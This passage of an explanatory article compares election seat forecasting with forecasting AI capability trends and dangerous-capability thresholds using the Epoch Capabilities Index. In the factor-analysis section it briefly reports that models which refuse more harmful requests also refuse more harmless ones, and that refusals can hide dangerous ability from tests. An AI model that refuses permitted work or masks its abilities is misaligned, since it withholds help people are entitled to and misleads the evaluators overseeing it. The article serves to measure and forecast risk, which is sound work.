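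*Exit Polling in a cold climate* (Curtice and Firth, 2007) uses probabilities to account for uncertainty about each constituency's vote. Adding up a party's probabilities of winning each seat also gives its expected seat total, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not the parts are independent. If each probability is right, the total is therefore right on average, even when errors are correlated across seats. The correlation changes only the spread around that average.

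The exit poll predicted Labour's majority exactly in 2005 and the Conservatives' number of seats exactly in 2010. It was four seats out for the largest party in 2017 and three out in 2019. According to the University of Warwick's *Impact of novel methodology for election exit-poll design and analysis*, the team used the same method throughout. But Firth (2019) advises people to expect errors of 5 to 15 seats for the main parties, and attributes the exact predictions to luck as much as statistics.

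### Errors that every seat shares

Adding up more seats does not remove the error if the polls understate a party everywhere. If the polls are two points too low for the party in all of the 100 toss-ups, its real chance in each seat is 69%, and its expected total is 69 instead of 50. That 19-seat error is almost four times the standard deviation that local errors produce on their own.

A forecaster does not know the size or direction of the national polling error in advance. If that error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard deviation of the seat total rises from 5 seats to between 18 and 19. With 400 toss-ups instead of 100, the standard deviation due to local errors would fall from 5% of the seats to 2.5%, while the part due to the national error would stay at about 18%. In a large legislature, nearly all the uncertainty about the total can come from the national polling error.

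Britain's polls had a shared error of this kind in 2015, when they put the two main parties level and pointed to a hung parliament, but the Conservatives won a majority. The Prospect article applied an error of the same size to the polls of November 2019, which suggested a Conservative majority of about 56, or 353 of the 650 seats. If Labour had this time done better than the polls suggested, the Conservatives would have won 317 seats, nine short of a majority. That is a difference of 36 seats. In 2017, by comparison, uniform swing applied to the true vote shares missed each party's total by five seats or fewer.

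Fisher's method accounts for uncertainty in the Conservatives' national lead over Labour by calculating seat totals at both ends of the lead's 95% range. It then uses a quarter of the difference between the two totals as the standard deviation. The range is based on past differences between polls and results, so even on the day before an election it is wider than sampling error alone would make it.

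### MRP and the argument over proportional swing

Uniform swing takes its local pattern entirely from the last election. To get a current pattern, a pollster would ideally poll every constituency separately, but even very large surveys are too small for that. YouGov (2019) averaged 167 respondents per constituency for its final forecast that year.

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) makes up for small local samples by combining answers from similar people in different places. The regression estimates how likely each type of person is to vote for each party, based on characteristics such as age, education and past vote, and on features of the constituency. "Multilevel" means that when the survey includes few people of one type, the estimate for that type depends more on data from similar groups. Poststratification then weights these estimates by the number of people of each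 type who live in a constituency. For example, suppose 60% of a constituency's voters belong to types that give Labour 30% of their votes, and the other 40% belong to types that give it 55%. Labour's estimated share is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 55, or 40%. In 2017 YouGov's model detected a sharp move to Labour among students, and so correctly predicted that the party could win Canterbury, which has many students.

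By 2024 Kellner was defending the uniform swing he had once dismissed. In Prospect, he accepted the national figures in an MRP poll by the company Focaldata but objected that it had not used uniform swing to turn them into seats. He then went through a forecast by another company, Survation, seat by seat. He noted that Survation had converted a 19-point Labour lead into a majority of 286, whereas uniform swing, adjusted for tactical voting and for Scotland, would give about 140. Survation also had the Conservatives gaining ground in ten of Labour's safest seats, including the Labour leader's own, despite a national swing of 15.5% to Labour. Kellner concluded that the model underestimated Labour where it was strong and overestimated it where it was weak, which amounts to arguing that b was too low in the straight line v′ = a + bv.

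Hanretty (2024), a political scientist who worked on Survation's model, defended the method against this criticism in *Why is the MRP so variable*. He accepted that MRP estimates implied something close to proportional swing, and that past British swings had been closer to uniform. He denied that this made the estimates wrong, because an MRP poll in April describes an election held in April, before the parties have told voters which candidates can win locally. As people learn this during the campaign, some of them vote tactically, and their answers come to reflect each party's existing strength in their constituency.

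To show the effect, Hanretty fitted a deliberately simple model to successive waves of the British Election Study, a long-running academic survey. The model used only the parties' previous vote shares in each of 534 English constituencies to predict how people there would vote. In early 2014, more than a year before an election, each extra point of past Liberal Democrat support predicted only about a third of a point of current support. The figure rose sharply around elections, and just before the 2017 election it was close to the full point that uniform swing requires. The model was the same each time, so the change must have come from the survey answers.

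This explains why an early MRP poll might look too proportional, but it does not explain the polls at the end of the 2024 campaign. Eight days before the vote, Fisher and Dibden (2024) reported in *Breaking the swingometer* that uniform change still gave the Conservatives about 190 seats, while the average MRP gave them fewer than 100. By then Hanretty had a different argument, based on the size of the Conservative collapse. If the party lost 20 points everywhere, its vote share would be negative in almost 90 seats. Because that is impossible, a 20-point national loss would require losses of more than 20 points in the other seats, which makes the swing more proportional. Focaldata had found a precedent in Scotland in 2015, where Labour's collapse was fully proportional and the party kept one seat.

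The Conservatives won 121 seats, closer to the average MRP forecast than to the uniform-swing forecast, and Hanretty concluded that the swing away from them had been proportional. Kellner's general objection to proportional swing therefore did not hold in that election. Part of the local pattern came from tactical voting. Miori and Green, in *The Most Disproportionate UK Election*, find more tactical voting between Labour and the Liberal Democrats where voters thought the race was competitive. They also find that Reform UK lowered the share Labour needed to win by taking votes from the Conservatives.

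### Good totals from bad seats

Kellner was still right that Survation's forecast for Labour was too high. The final version predicted 470 seats, with a 95% range of 439 to 500. Labour won 411, or 412 on counts that include the Speaker. Hanretty (2024), in *2024 general election MRP model post-mortem*, traced most of the error to the model's estimate of Labour's national vote share, which was 40.7% when the actual share was 34.7%. He reweighted the survey to match the true national shares and ran the model again. The new average was 405.5 Labour seats, which reduced the error from 59 seats to less than six.

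The correction reduced the errors in individual constituencies much less. The typical error in Labour's local vote share (the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses) fell from 8.4 points to 6.3. The model was still far off in many constituencies, but with the shared error gone, the remaining errors mostly cancelled out in the seat total.

Uniform swing, given the same inflated vote for Labour, produced 379 Labour seats. That was closer to the result than Survation's 470, but only because the overestimate of Labour's vote offset an underestimate of the seats it would win per vote. It gave the Conservatives 195 seats, 74 too many. Its typical error in Labour's constituency vote share was 11.3 points. YouGov (2024) used a correction it calls "unwinding", which limits how proportional the swing can be, based on the spread of past constituency results. It called 92%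 of seats correctly. Hanretty suspects that such corrections can hide an unrepresentative sample by bringing the headline total closer to the truth.

An accurate seat total is therefore poor evidence that a model predicted the right winner in each seat. Rosenbaum, in *Election prediction models*, counted the seats in which each of 13 models named the wrong winner in 2024. Seven of those models are listed below, with the error in Labour's total measured against 412 seats.

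| Model | Labour seats forecast | Error in total | Seats with the wrong winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain Predicts | 418 | +6 | 80 |
| More in Common | 430 | +18 | 83 |
| YouGov | 431 | +19 | 53 |
| Election Maps | 432 | +20 | 62 |
| Focaldata | 444 | +32 | 80 |
| Survation | 470 | +58 | 100 |
| Savanta | 516 | +104 | 134 |

Britain Predicts, the *New Statesman* magazine's model, came closest to Labour's seat total. Inglesby found in *Evaluating Predictions for the General Election* that the model's seat totals across all parties were also more accurate than the exit poll's. But it predicted that Labour would win 33 seats it lost and lose 26 it won. Focaldata named the wrong winner just as often, but its errors were less evenly balanced, so its Labour total was 32 seats out. YouGov named the fewest wrong winners, although its Labour total was three times as far out as that of Britain Predicts.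 Averaging the models would not have corrected every error, since all 13 were wrong about the same 12 seats, several of which had strong independent candidates.

The percentage of seats called correctly can be misleading too, because most seats are safe and almost any model will get them right. In *General election polling goes geographical*, Johnston, Jones and colleagues (2018) looked separately at 85 English and Welsh seats where the Conservatives and Labour had finished within ten points of each other at the previous election. In 2017 YouGov's model called 93% of all seats correctly but only 68 of those 85, or 80%. An MRP model that Hanretty built from public survey data called 86% of all seats correctly but only 42 of the 85, about as many as a coin toss would have. A model can forecast a total well while being wrong about many of its parts, so anyone forecasting one close seat, or one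 capability threshold, needs to check the model's record on close cases.

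## How a capability index is built and how far its trend can be trusted

An index of AI capability has no natural unit, unlike the national vote share that election swing models start from, where a percentage point is one voter in every hundred. The index's builders have to choose the tests, an equation that converts scores into positions on a scale, and a way of numbering that scale. A forecast based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) depends on all of these choices, though some matter much more than others.

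### From scores to positions on a scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, proposed the equation behind the index. The score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid, an S-curve that converts any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope, α_b, sets how steeply scores rise with capability. It is high if the tasks are about equally hard and low if they range from easy to very hard. On the two invented benchmarks in the opening section, where a model at 150 got half the tasks right, the slopes were about 0.3 and 0.1 per index point.

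Run backwards, the equation turns two scores on the same benchmark into a difference in capability. If the scores are s₁ and s₂, then

C₁ − C₂ = [ln(s₁/(1 − s₁)) − ln(s₂/(1 − s₂))]/α_b

Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.2 per index point, and two models score 73% and 50%. The log-odds of these scores are 0.99 and 0, and dividing the difference by the slope puts the models 5.0 index points apart. Two models that score 95% and 88% are 4.8 index points apart. A rise of 7 percentage points near the top of the benchmark therefore adds almost as much to the index as a rise of 23 percentage points near the middle.

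Real scores are noisier. In data that Epoch AI published with an early version of the index, GPT-5 nano scored 8% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had an index of 138.8. GPT-5 mini, on a medium setting, scored 19% and had an index of 142.0. The log-odds of the two scores differ by 0.99 and the indexes by 3.15, so the slope would be 0.31 if luck had affected neither score. Two scores are too few to separate the slope from luck, and each model's index also depends on every other benchmark it was tested on.

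### Joining benchmarks that different models took

Hardly any model has been tested on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Old models were never run on the newest benchmarks, and developers stop running the oldest ones once they are saturated. The models tested on both old and new benchmarks link them on a single scale.

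Suppose an old benchmark and a new one both have a slope of 0.2, and one model scores 90% on the old benchmark and 20% on the new one. Its 90% score puts it 11.0 points above the old benchmark's difficulty, and its 20% score puts it 6.9 points below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 17.9 points harder. A 2023 model that scored 50% on the old benchmark and a 2026 model that scored 50% on the new one must then be 17.9 points apart, even though they have no test in common.

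The join depends on the accuracy of the scores that link the two benchmarks. If the linking model had scored 95% on the old benchmark instead of 90%, the gap would be 21.7 points, and every model measured only on the new benchmark would move up by almost four points. Using many linking models reduces this kind of error, which is one reason Ho and colleagues dropped any model with three or fewer scores. Their procedure also estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, rather than linking benchmarks in pairs, and picks the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The estimates are least certain for the newest and hardest benchmarks, where nearly every model scores close to zero, in the flat part of the S-curve. Ho and colleagues think their method overstates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

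The equation uses only differences between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 to both would leave every predicted score unchanged. Doubling both and halving all the slopes would also change nothing, so the analyst has to fix two numbers by convention. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI sets the same two models to 130 and 150, so one unit on the original scale is about 24 index points. Because the zero is arbitrary, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

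### What the published intervals cover

In data running to December 2025, Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro an index of 154.0, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. By September 2026, with more results in the fit, the model's index was 153.1, with a 90% interval of 151.3 to 155.1. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest index in the September data, at 162.5, with an interval of 159.3 to 165.8.

These intervals come from fitting the same equation many times to resampled data and recording how much each model's estimated capability changes. They cover the uncertainty from limited, noisy scores, but they can't cover an error in the equation or a gap in the whole collection of benchmarks, because every refit would share it.

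Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because their scores are fixed by definition. The further a model is from these two anchors, the wider its interval tends to be. The interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which is almost level with GPT-5, but 6.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and 9.3 for the original GPT-4. When a refit changes the distance between the anchors on the original scale, the whole index stretches or shrinks. Models far from the anchors move the most, and models with similar scores move together.

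New results can also reverse the order of two models with close scores. GPT-5.2 was two points behind Gemini 3 Pro in the 2025 data but a quarter of a point ahead in the September 2026 data. Rankings also shifted on a rival index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its first assessment of OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, put Astra level with GPT-5.6 Sol on 61 points and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Astra at 53, level with Fable 5.1 and six points above Sol. Astra's score had fallen by eight points, so the company had evidently changed the tests or the scale in between.

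The scores that go into an index can be biased upward or downward. Developers may publish only their flattering results, which Epoch AI tries to offset by running some benchmarks itself and collecting others from independent leaderboards. Safeguards can lower scores. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Most of these were science questions, and the published score blended the two models' answers. The blended score is a fair measure of what a customer gets, but it may understate what the model could do without safeguards, which is what a forecaster of biological risk wants to know.

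### The trend and the 2024 acceleration

To see whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record on the index. It fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, trying 5,000 possible dates for the point where the lines met. The errors were smallest when the lines met at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it.

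A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, that penalise extra parameters. AIC favoured the bent line by about 13 to 1 and BIC by about 6 to 1. The bent line was also preferred in most of 2,000 resampled datasets. The bend's size and date are much less certain than its existence. The 90% ranges are 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier slope and 13 to 18 for the later one, and the bend could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024.

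Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, in an earlier version of the same data. Progress sped up by a factor of 1.95, just short of the factor of 2 they required to count an acceleration as detected. But in their earlier tests on simulated data with a constant pace of progress, the detector reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. If a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that progress has recently doubled in speed, a reported acceleration raises that chance to only about 40%, even if the detector never misses a real doubling.

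Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress, fitting each curve to earlier data and checking its predictions against later data. Two separate lines described the ECI best, one for reasoning models, which work through a long series of intermediate steps before answering, and one for all other models. In its September 2026 update, Epoch AI put the slopes at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest.

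These two lines don't meet on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. One is at 137.3 and the other at 132.6. If these lines are right, reasoning models brought a one-off jump of almost five points as well as a steeper slope. Another jump of that size would make every forecast date based on the index about four months earlier.

Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely, because several curves that keep bending upwards fit the data nearly as well as the pair of lines. Such curves can be similar over past data and still give very different forecasts for 2028. The estimated growth rate also depends on the starting date. When Ho and colleagues added models from before 2023, their average slope fell from about 13 index points a year to about 10.

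The table lists every record-setting model from GPT-5 to the end of the September 2026 data. The last column is each model's index minus the value of Epoch AI's reasoning line on the model's release date.

| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval | Distance from trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | −1.0 |
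| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | +0.5 |

No other model in those data beat Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 161.1 in July and Claude Opus 5 reached 161.6 two weeks later, both about two points below the trend line. Epoch AI fits the line only to models that set a record, so these two scores aren't evidence of a slowdown. The line's forecast for a record-setting model released on 3 December 2026 is 168.8, with a 90% band of 165.2 to 175.0.

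### Whether the points are equal in size

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But this equality depends on the sigmoid, which Ho and colleagues chose for simplicity.

Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the sigmoid with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The line fitted the scores about as well, with an R² of 0.868 compared with 0.864, but the two curves imply quite different differences in capability from the same scores. A rise from 88% to 95% represents 96% as much improvement as a rise from 50% to 73% on the sigmoid, but 30% as much on the straight line.

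The problem goes beyond these two curves. Suppose someone doubled every distance above 150, so that a model at 160 moved to 170 and a model at 165 moved to 180. If they redrew each benchmark's curve to match, every predicted score would stay the same. The redrawn curves would no longer be sigmoids, but the only reason to reject them is the assumption that all benchmark curves share one shape and differ only in position and steepness. It isn't obvious why the curves for a common-sense quiz and a set of research-level mathematics problems should have the same shape. Without that assumption, benchmark scores can show which of two models is more capable but not by how much.

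This affects forecast dates, because progress that is steady on one scale is not steady on another. METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. When the ECI launched, five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. Suppose this rule held exactly, and the record ECI score rose from 150 to 160 in about nine months. Extending the index in a straight line would give a score of 170 about nine months later, while extending the time horizon in a straight line would give the same level of ability after about 36 months. There is better reason to extend the index in a straight line, because 13 record-setting reasoning models in a row have scored within about two points of one. That is good evidence for extending the line a few months, but much weaker evidence for extending it several years.

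### Benchmarks chosen to separate current models

People build benchmarks to tell current models apart, so they avoid tasks that every model passes or every model fails. They also test what developers are trying to improve. A change in the tests can therefore be mistaken for a change in the models.

Suppose a new model gains 10 points in programming and 2 points in everything else. An index that gives programming half the weight would rise by 6 points. If many new programming benchmarks raised that weight to four-fifths, the same gains would raise the index by 8.4 points, and progress would appear 40% faster. The fitted index has no explicit weights, but adding many benchmarks of one kind has a similar effect.

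This is a serious worry for the 2024 break, which is estimated at 8 April. Of the 39 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list, 22 appeared after that date and only one appeared in the 17 months before it. The trends before and after the break are therefore based largely on different generations of tests, and many of the newer tests involve mathematics, programming or long series of steps, which reasoning models are good at.

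To test whether the trend depends on the choice of benchmarks, Ho and colleagues refitted the model to 100 random selections of them. The median slope was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the slopes were between 0.43 and 0.64, or about 10 to 15 index points a year. The broad slope therefore doesn't depend on a handful of tests. They also compared benchmarks on which leading developers had published scores with benchmarks those developers had ignored. AI models did better on the publicised ones by less than three months' worth of progress, a difference small enough to be chance.

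These checks support the average slope more than the acceleration. A random selection from a collection that leans towards programming will usually lean the same way. Other measures of progress would help if they used different material, but most don't. Epoch AI found an acceleration in METR's time horizon and in an index of mathematics benchmarks, but it noted that all three accelerating measures, including the ECI, concentrate on programming and mathematics. Those fields are easy to train models on because computers can check the answers automatically. The fourth measure, WeirdML, uses unusual machine-learning tasks and showed no acceleration. It may have missed one, because it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. A forecaster can be fairly confident that the record has risen by more than 10 points a year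 since 2024, but less confident that progress outside programming and mathematics sped up when the index did.

### Forecasts that need only the order of models

Some safety decisions don't depend on the size of a point on the index. For example, a developer could repeat its biological-weapons tests whenever a new model outranks every model it has already tested. This rule depends only on the order of the models, so stretching the scale wouldn't affect it.

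The same is true of estimates of how far one developer trails another, if they are measured in months instead of points. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In Epoch AI's data, the first model from a Chinese developer to score higher was Z.ai's GLM-5.1, eight months later in April 2026. If GPT-5 had crossed a capability threshold, that lag would give a rough idea of when other developers might follow. Stretching the scale would not change the lag, but measurement error could, because GLM-5.1's interval runs from 149.3 to 152.0, which includes GPT-5's score. Forecasts based on the order of models are safest when the models' scores are several points apart. They also assume that models rank similarly on the dangerous ability and on the index, which may not hold for a model that specialises in one field.

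A forecast that depends on a distance or a speed needs true intervals, meaning that a point represents the same improvement anywhere on the scale. To predict when the record will reach 175, a forecaster has to assume that the points between 165 and 175 will take about as long as earlier ones did. A forecaster also needs equal intervals to claim that a model is "halfway" to a threshold or to define a threshold by the slope of the index. Without them, the margin between a model and a threshold is hard to interpret, because two points might represent a small improvement in one part of the scale and a large one in another.

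### Measurement error, scatter and changes of slope

An index forecast can go wrong because someone mismeasured the models, because the next model isn't typical, or because the pace of progress changes. These errors differ in size and in what can be done about them.

Measurement error is the difference between a model's published index and the index it would have with unlimited testing. Claude Fable 5's interval implies a standard deviation of about two points, or seven weeks of progress at the current rate. More tests would reduce this error. The record-setters are closer to the trend line than they would probably be if each had an independent error of that size, so neighbouring models seem to share much of the error. Averaging over more models doesn't reduce a shared error. The record is also biased slightly upward, because a model is more likely to set a record if luck has raised its score.

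Scatter is how far models fall above or below the trend. For the 13 record-setting reasoning models, the typical distance is 1.2 points, or about a month of progress. Extra testing would remove only the part of this scatter that comes from measurement error. The rest reflects real differences between models and the uneven timing of releases. Epoch AI's 90% band includes both scatter and measurement error by combining lines fitted to 500 resampled versions of the index with the scatter around each line.

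The band doesn't allow for a future change of slope, because each of those lines continues at a constant rate. Ho and colleagues suggest that progress could slow if developers can't keep increasing their computing power as quickly, or speed up if AI takes over more AI research. In their simulations, a doubling of the pace took two to three months to detect, even when every model sped up. In their back-test, a line fitted to data from before September 2024, when the first reasoning models arrived, was only slightly too low over the following year. But the error from a missed change grows with the length of the forecast. On Epoch AI's first estimate, the record's pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in 2024. A forecast that missed a change of that size would be 1.8 points too low after three months and more than 14 points too low after two years, which is more than the full width of the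 90% band for December 2026.

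## From the index to one dangerous capability

Two models with the same index can differ in how well they break into a network or plan a biology experiment, so a forecaster needs a second step to estimate the particular ability from the index. Election forecasters use swing arithmetic to estimate one district's result from the national vote. The same method works here, though several of its quantities are much harder to measure.

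### An equation for one capability

Let θ be a model's aggregate index and y_k its ability at one dangerous task, such as exploiting flaws in software. The simplest link between them is

y_k = λ_k·θ + u_k

The loading, λ_k, is how much the specific ability rises when the index rises by one point. The residual, u_k, is the part of a model's specific ability that its index does not predict. The zero point of y_k is arbitrary, so an analyst can choose it to make the residuals average zero across models. A model crosses the threshold when y_k reaches c_k, the level of ability that the safety framework describes.

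| Elections | AI capabilities | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| National vote share, V | Aggregate index, θ | The vote is an average of all the districts, but the index includes almost no tests of hacking |
| Vote share in one district, v | One dangerous capability, y_k | Officials count votes, while testers estimate abilities |
| Winning line, 50% with two parties | Capability threshold, c_k | A threshold is a description with no agreed test score |
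| Proportional swing, v/V local points per national point | Loading, λ_k | The last election supplies v/V, but analysts have to estimate a loading from past models |
| Local swing | Residual, u_k | A developer can raise it by training for one domain |

Under uniform swing, every district has a loading of 1. Under proportional swing, District 9 of the invented country has a loading of 63/48, or 1.31.

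The loading determines how quickly a margin closes as the index rises. Suppose a model is 10 points short of a threshold and the index rises by 14 points a year, Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning models. Later models will close the gap in about nine months if the loading is 1, four months if it is 2, and 17 months if it is 0.5.

The residual changes the index at which each model crosses. Setting y_k equal to c_k and solving for the index gives

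θ = (c_k − u_k)/λ_k

If the loading is 1 and the threshold is at 170, a model with a residual of +5 crosses at an index of 165, and one with a residual of −5 crosses at 175. Those scores are almost nine months apart at the current pace. So even if everyone agrees on what the threshold means, models can cross it at different index scores.

A local swing is a change, so it strictly corresponds to the change in the residual from one model to the next, rather than to the residual itself, which is a level. This distinction is useful when a developer's models are consistently better at something than expected from their index. A forecaster can then expect the same of the next model, just as a political party expects to do well again in its strongholds.

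Psychologists use factor models of this kind to separate general intelligence from specific skills. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a more detailed version, the bifactor model, in which a general factor affects every question and a second factor affects only the questions in one benchmark. Forecasters can similarly split a residual into a part shared by all tests of a domain and a part specific to one test. A model that does 6 points better than expected on one hacking benchmark and no better on five others was probably lucky or well prepared for that test, but one that does 6 points better on all six is probably closer to the threshold than its index alone would lead forecasters to expect.

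### Where the comparison with elections fails

A party knows exactly how many votes it won in a district last time, and the law fixes what it needs to win, but for a dangerous capability, both the model's current ability and the threshold are uncertain. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes testing models on simulated company networks that have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that takes over such a network may or may not be able to take over a well-defended one. Suppose the standard error is 3 points for the model's current ability and 4 points for the threshold. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the margin between them is 5 points, or about four months of progress, before adding any forecasting error.

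The national vote is also made up of the district votes, so a party that beats its national swing in some districts has to fall short of it in others. Dangerous capabilities aren't constrained this way because they are mostly outside the index. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index uses almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Hacking and biology abilities could therefore both rise faster than the index at the same time, for years, without pulling it up much.

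Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity index uses 34 additional benchmarks. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 is as good at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160, so its residual is 5 points. These indexes are much less useful for estimating loadings, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, which forces the average loading to be close to 1. They can show that one company's models have become unusually good at mathematics, but not whether mathematics is improving faster than hacking.

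The first AI model to cross a capability threshold will be the best at that task, which may not be the model with the highest index, so a forecaster who follows only the top model could miss the first crossing. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field. Even without specialised models, the first crossing tends to come earlier when there are more developers. Suppose five companies have models with the same index, a loading of 1 and independent residuals with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the five will typically be almost 6 points above their average, so the first crossing will come about five months earlier than forecast from the average model.

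### How much one number explains

The median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, given in the opening section, measures how well one test predicts another. The index is a better predictor because it draws on many tests. Epoch AI found that the index's correlations with its component benchmarks ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. That leaves 19% of the variation unexplained for the median benchmark and 79% for the worst. Since these benchmarks are all part of the index, the correlation with an outside test would probably be lower.

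Principal component analysis instead finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it is close to an ordinary average. Some of the remaining variation is random error rather than specific ability, and the analysis also had to fill in missing scores using the five most similar cases.

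The second component was borderline significant, and the rest were no larger than random data would produce. Models scored highly on the second component if they were good at long computer tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised this pattern as "Claude", Anthropic's family of models. The five highest-scoring models were all Claudes and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 last. Because these residuals grouped by company and matched what Anthropic was known to be working on, they look more like a result of the company's priorities than like noise.

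In other data, the general factor explains a larger share of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Every benchmark had a standardised loading above 0.76, so the factor accounted for at least 58% of the variation on each. Scores on standard benchmarks may well correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a test of, say, laboratory troubleshooting.

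Safety tests agree with each other much less. On eight benchmarks of behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that one factor explained only 47% of the variation, and that an adequate fit needed three factors. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Refusals can hide dangerous ability, which these benchmarks don't measure. A model that declines to attempt a hacking test may score as badly as one that can't do it.

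Researchers have also rebuilt the index with four axes of ability instead of one, roughly corresponding to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long computer tasks and older question-answering tests. The four-axis version was much better at predicting scores withheld from the fit. Tests of knowledge related to chemical and biological weapons fell on the scientific axis, along with ordinary graduate-level science questions, so a science index might track that knowledge better than a general one. But the fit included human test-takers, whose strengths differ greatly from those of AI models, which gives four axes an advantage they might not have among models alone. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced different axes.

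For most dangerous capabilities, the relevant test is how well an index predicts scores that were not used to build it. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this kind of prediction by withholding some subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Kearns's method treats a model's size as one cause of its abilities, separate from the abilities themselves, and it predicted unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than an existing method that extracts components from the scores. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in ordinary factor models is largely a stand-in for model size. A single factor can therefore fit existing scores well without being the best predictor of scores on a new task. Ho and colleagues' R² of 0.86 for the index's equation measures only how well it fits the scores that determined the index.

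### Old models and current ones

Most of these correlations come from samples that mix models from different years. Almost any 2025 model beats almost any 2020 model on every benchmark, so including both makes the benchmarks look correlated. Epoch AI notes that the METR time-horizon results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to a Claude model from 2025. That range raises the METR benchmark's correlation with any other that covers the same years.

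A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two abilities both have a loading of 1 and independent residuals with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the index itself has a standard deviation of s points among the models in the sample, the correlation between the two abilities is

s²/(s² + 25)

In a sample covering many years, s might be 15, which gives a correlation of 0.90. Among the leading models at any one time, s might be 3, which gives 0.26. The residuals are the same size in both samples, but the correlation is lower in the second because the models differ less in general ability.

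With these numbers, a model 20 points ahead of another on the index is almost certain to be better at either ability, but a model 3 points ahead has only a two-in-three chance. Current models are often closer than that. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied on 166, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. A forecaster could not have predicted from the index which model in either pair would cross a cyber threshold first.

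Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to avoid this problem by analysing each period separately, using four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. For eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the first component explained 92% of the variation, and the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.90. For models from September 2024 onwards, these fell to 64% and 0.43. Krakauer interprets the drop as a sign of specialisation after reasoning models arrived.

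That interpretation may be right, but the later period contains only four models. With that few, the first component must explain at least a third of the variation whatever the scores are, and one unusual result can change the answer considerably. Some of the benchmarks were also close to saturated by then, so small random errors would have affected the rankings more. The arithmetic for a narrow range of models is much better established than the claim that models have become more specialised.

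### Training for one domain

The same benchmark data could have two explanations. There may be one underlying ability, and raising it improves the model at everything. Or there may be many unrelated abilities that rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Epoch AI calls the first possibility "deep" and the second "contingent".

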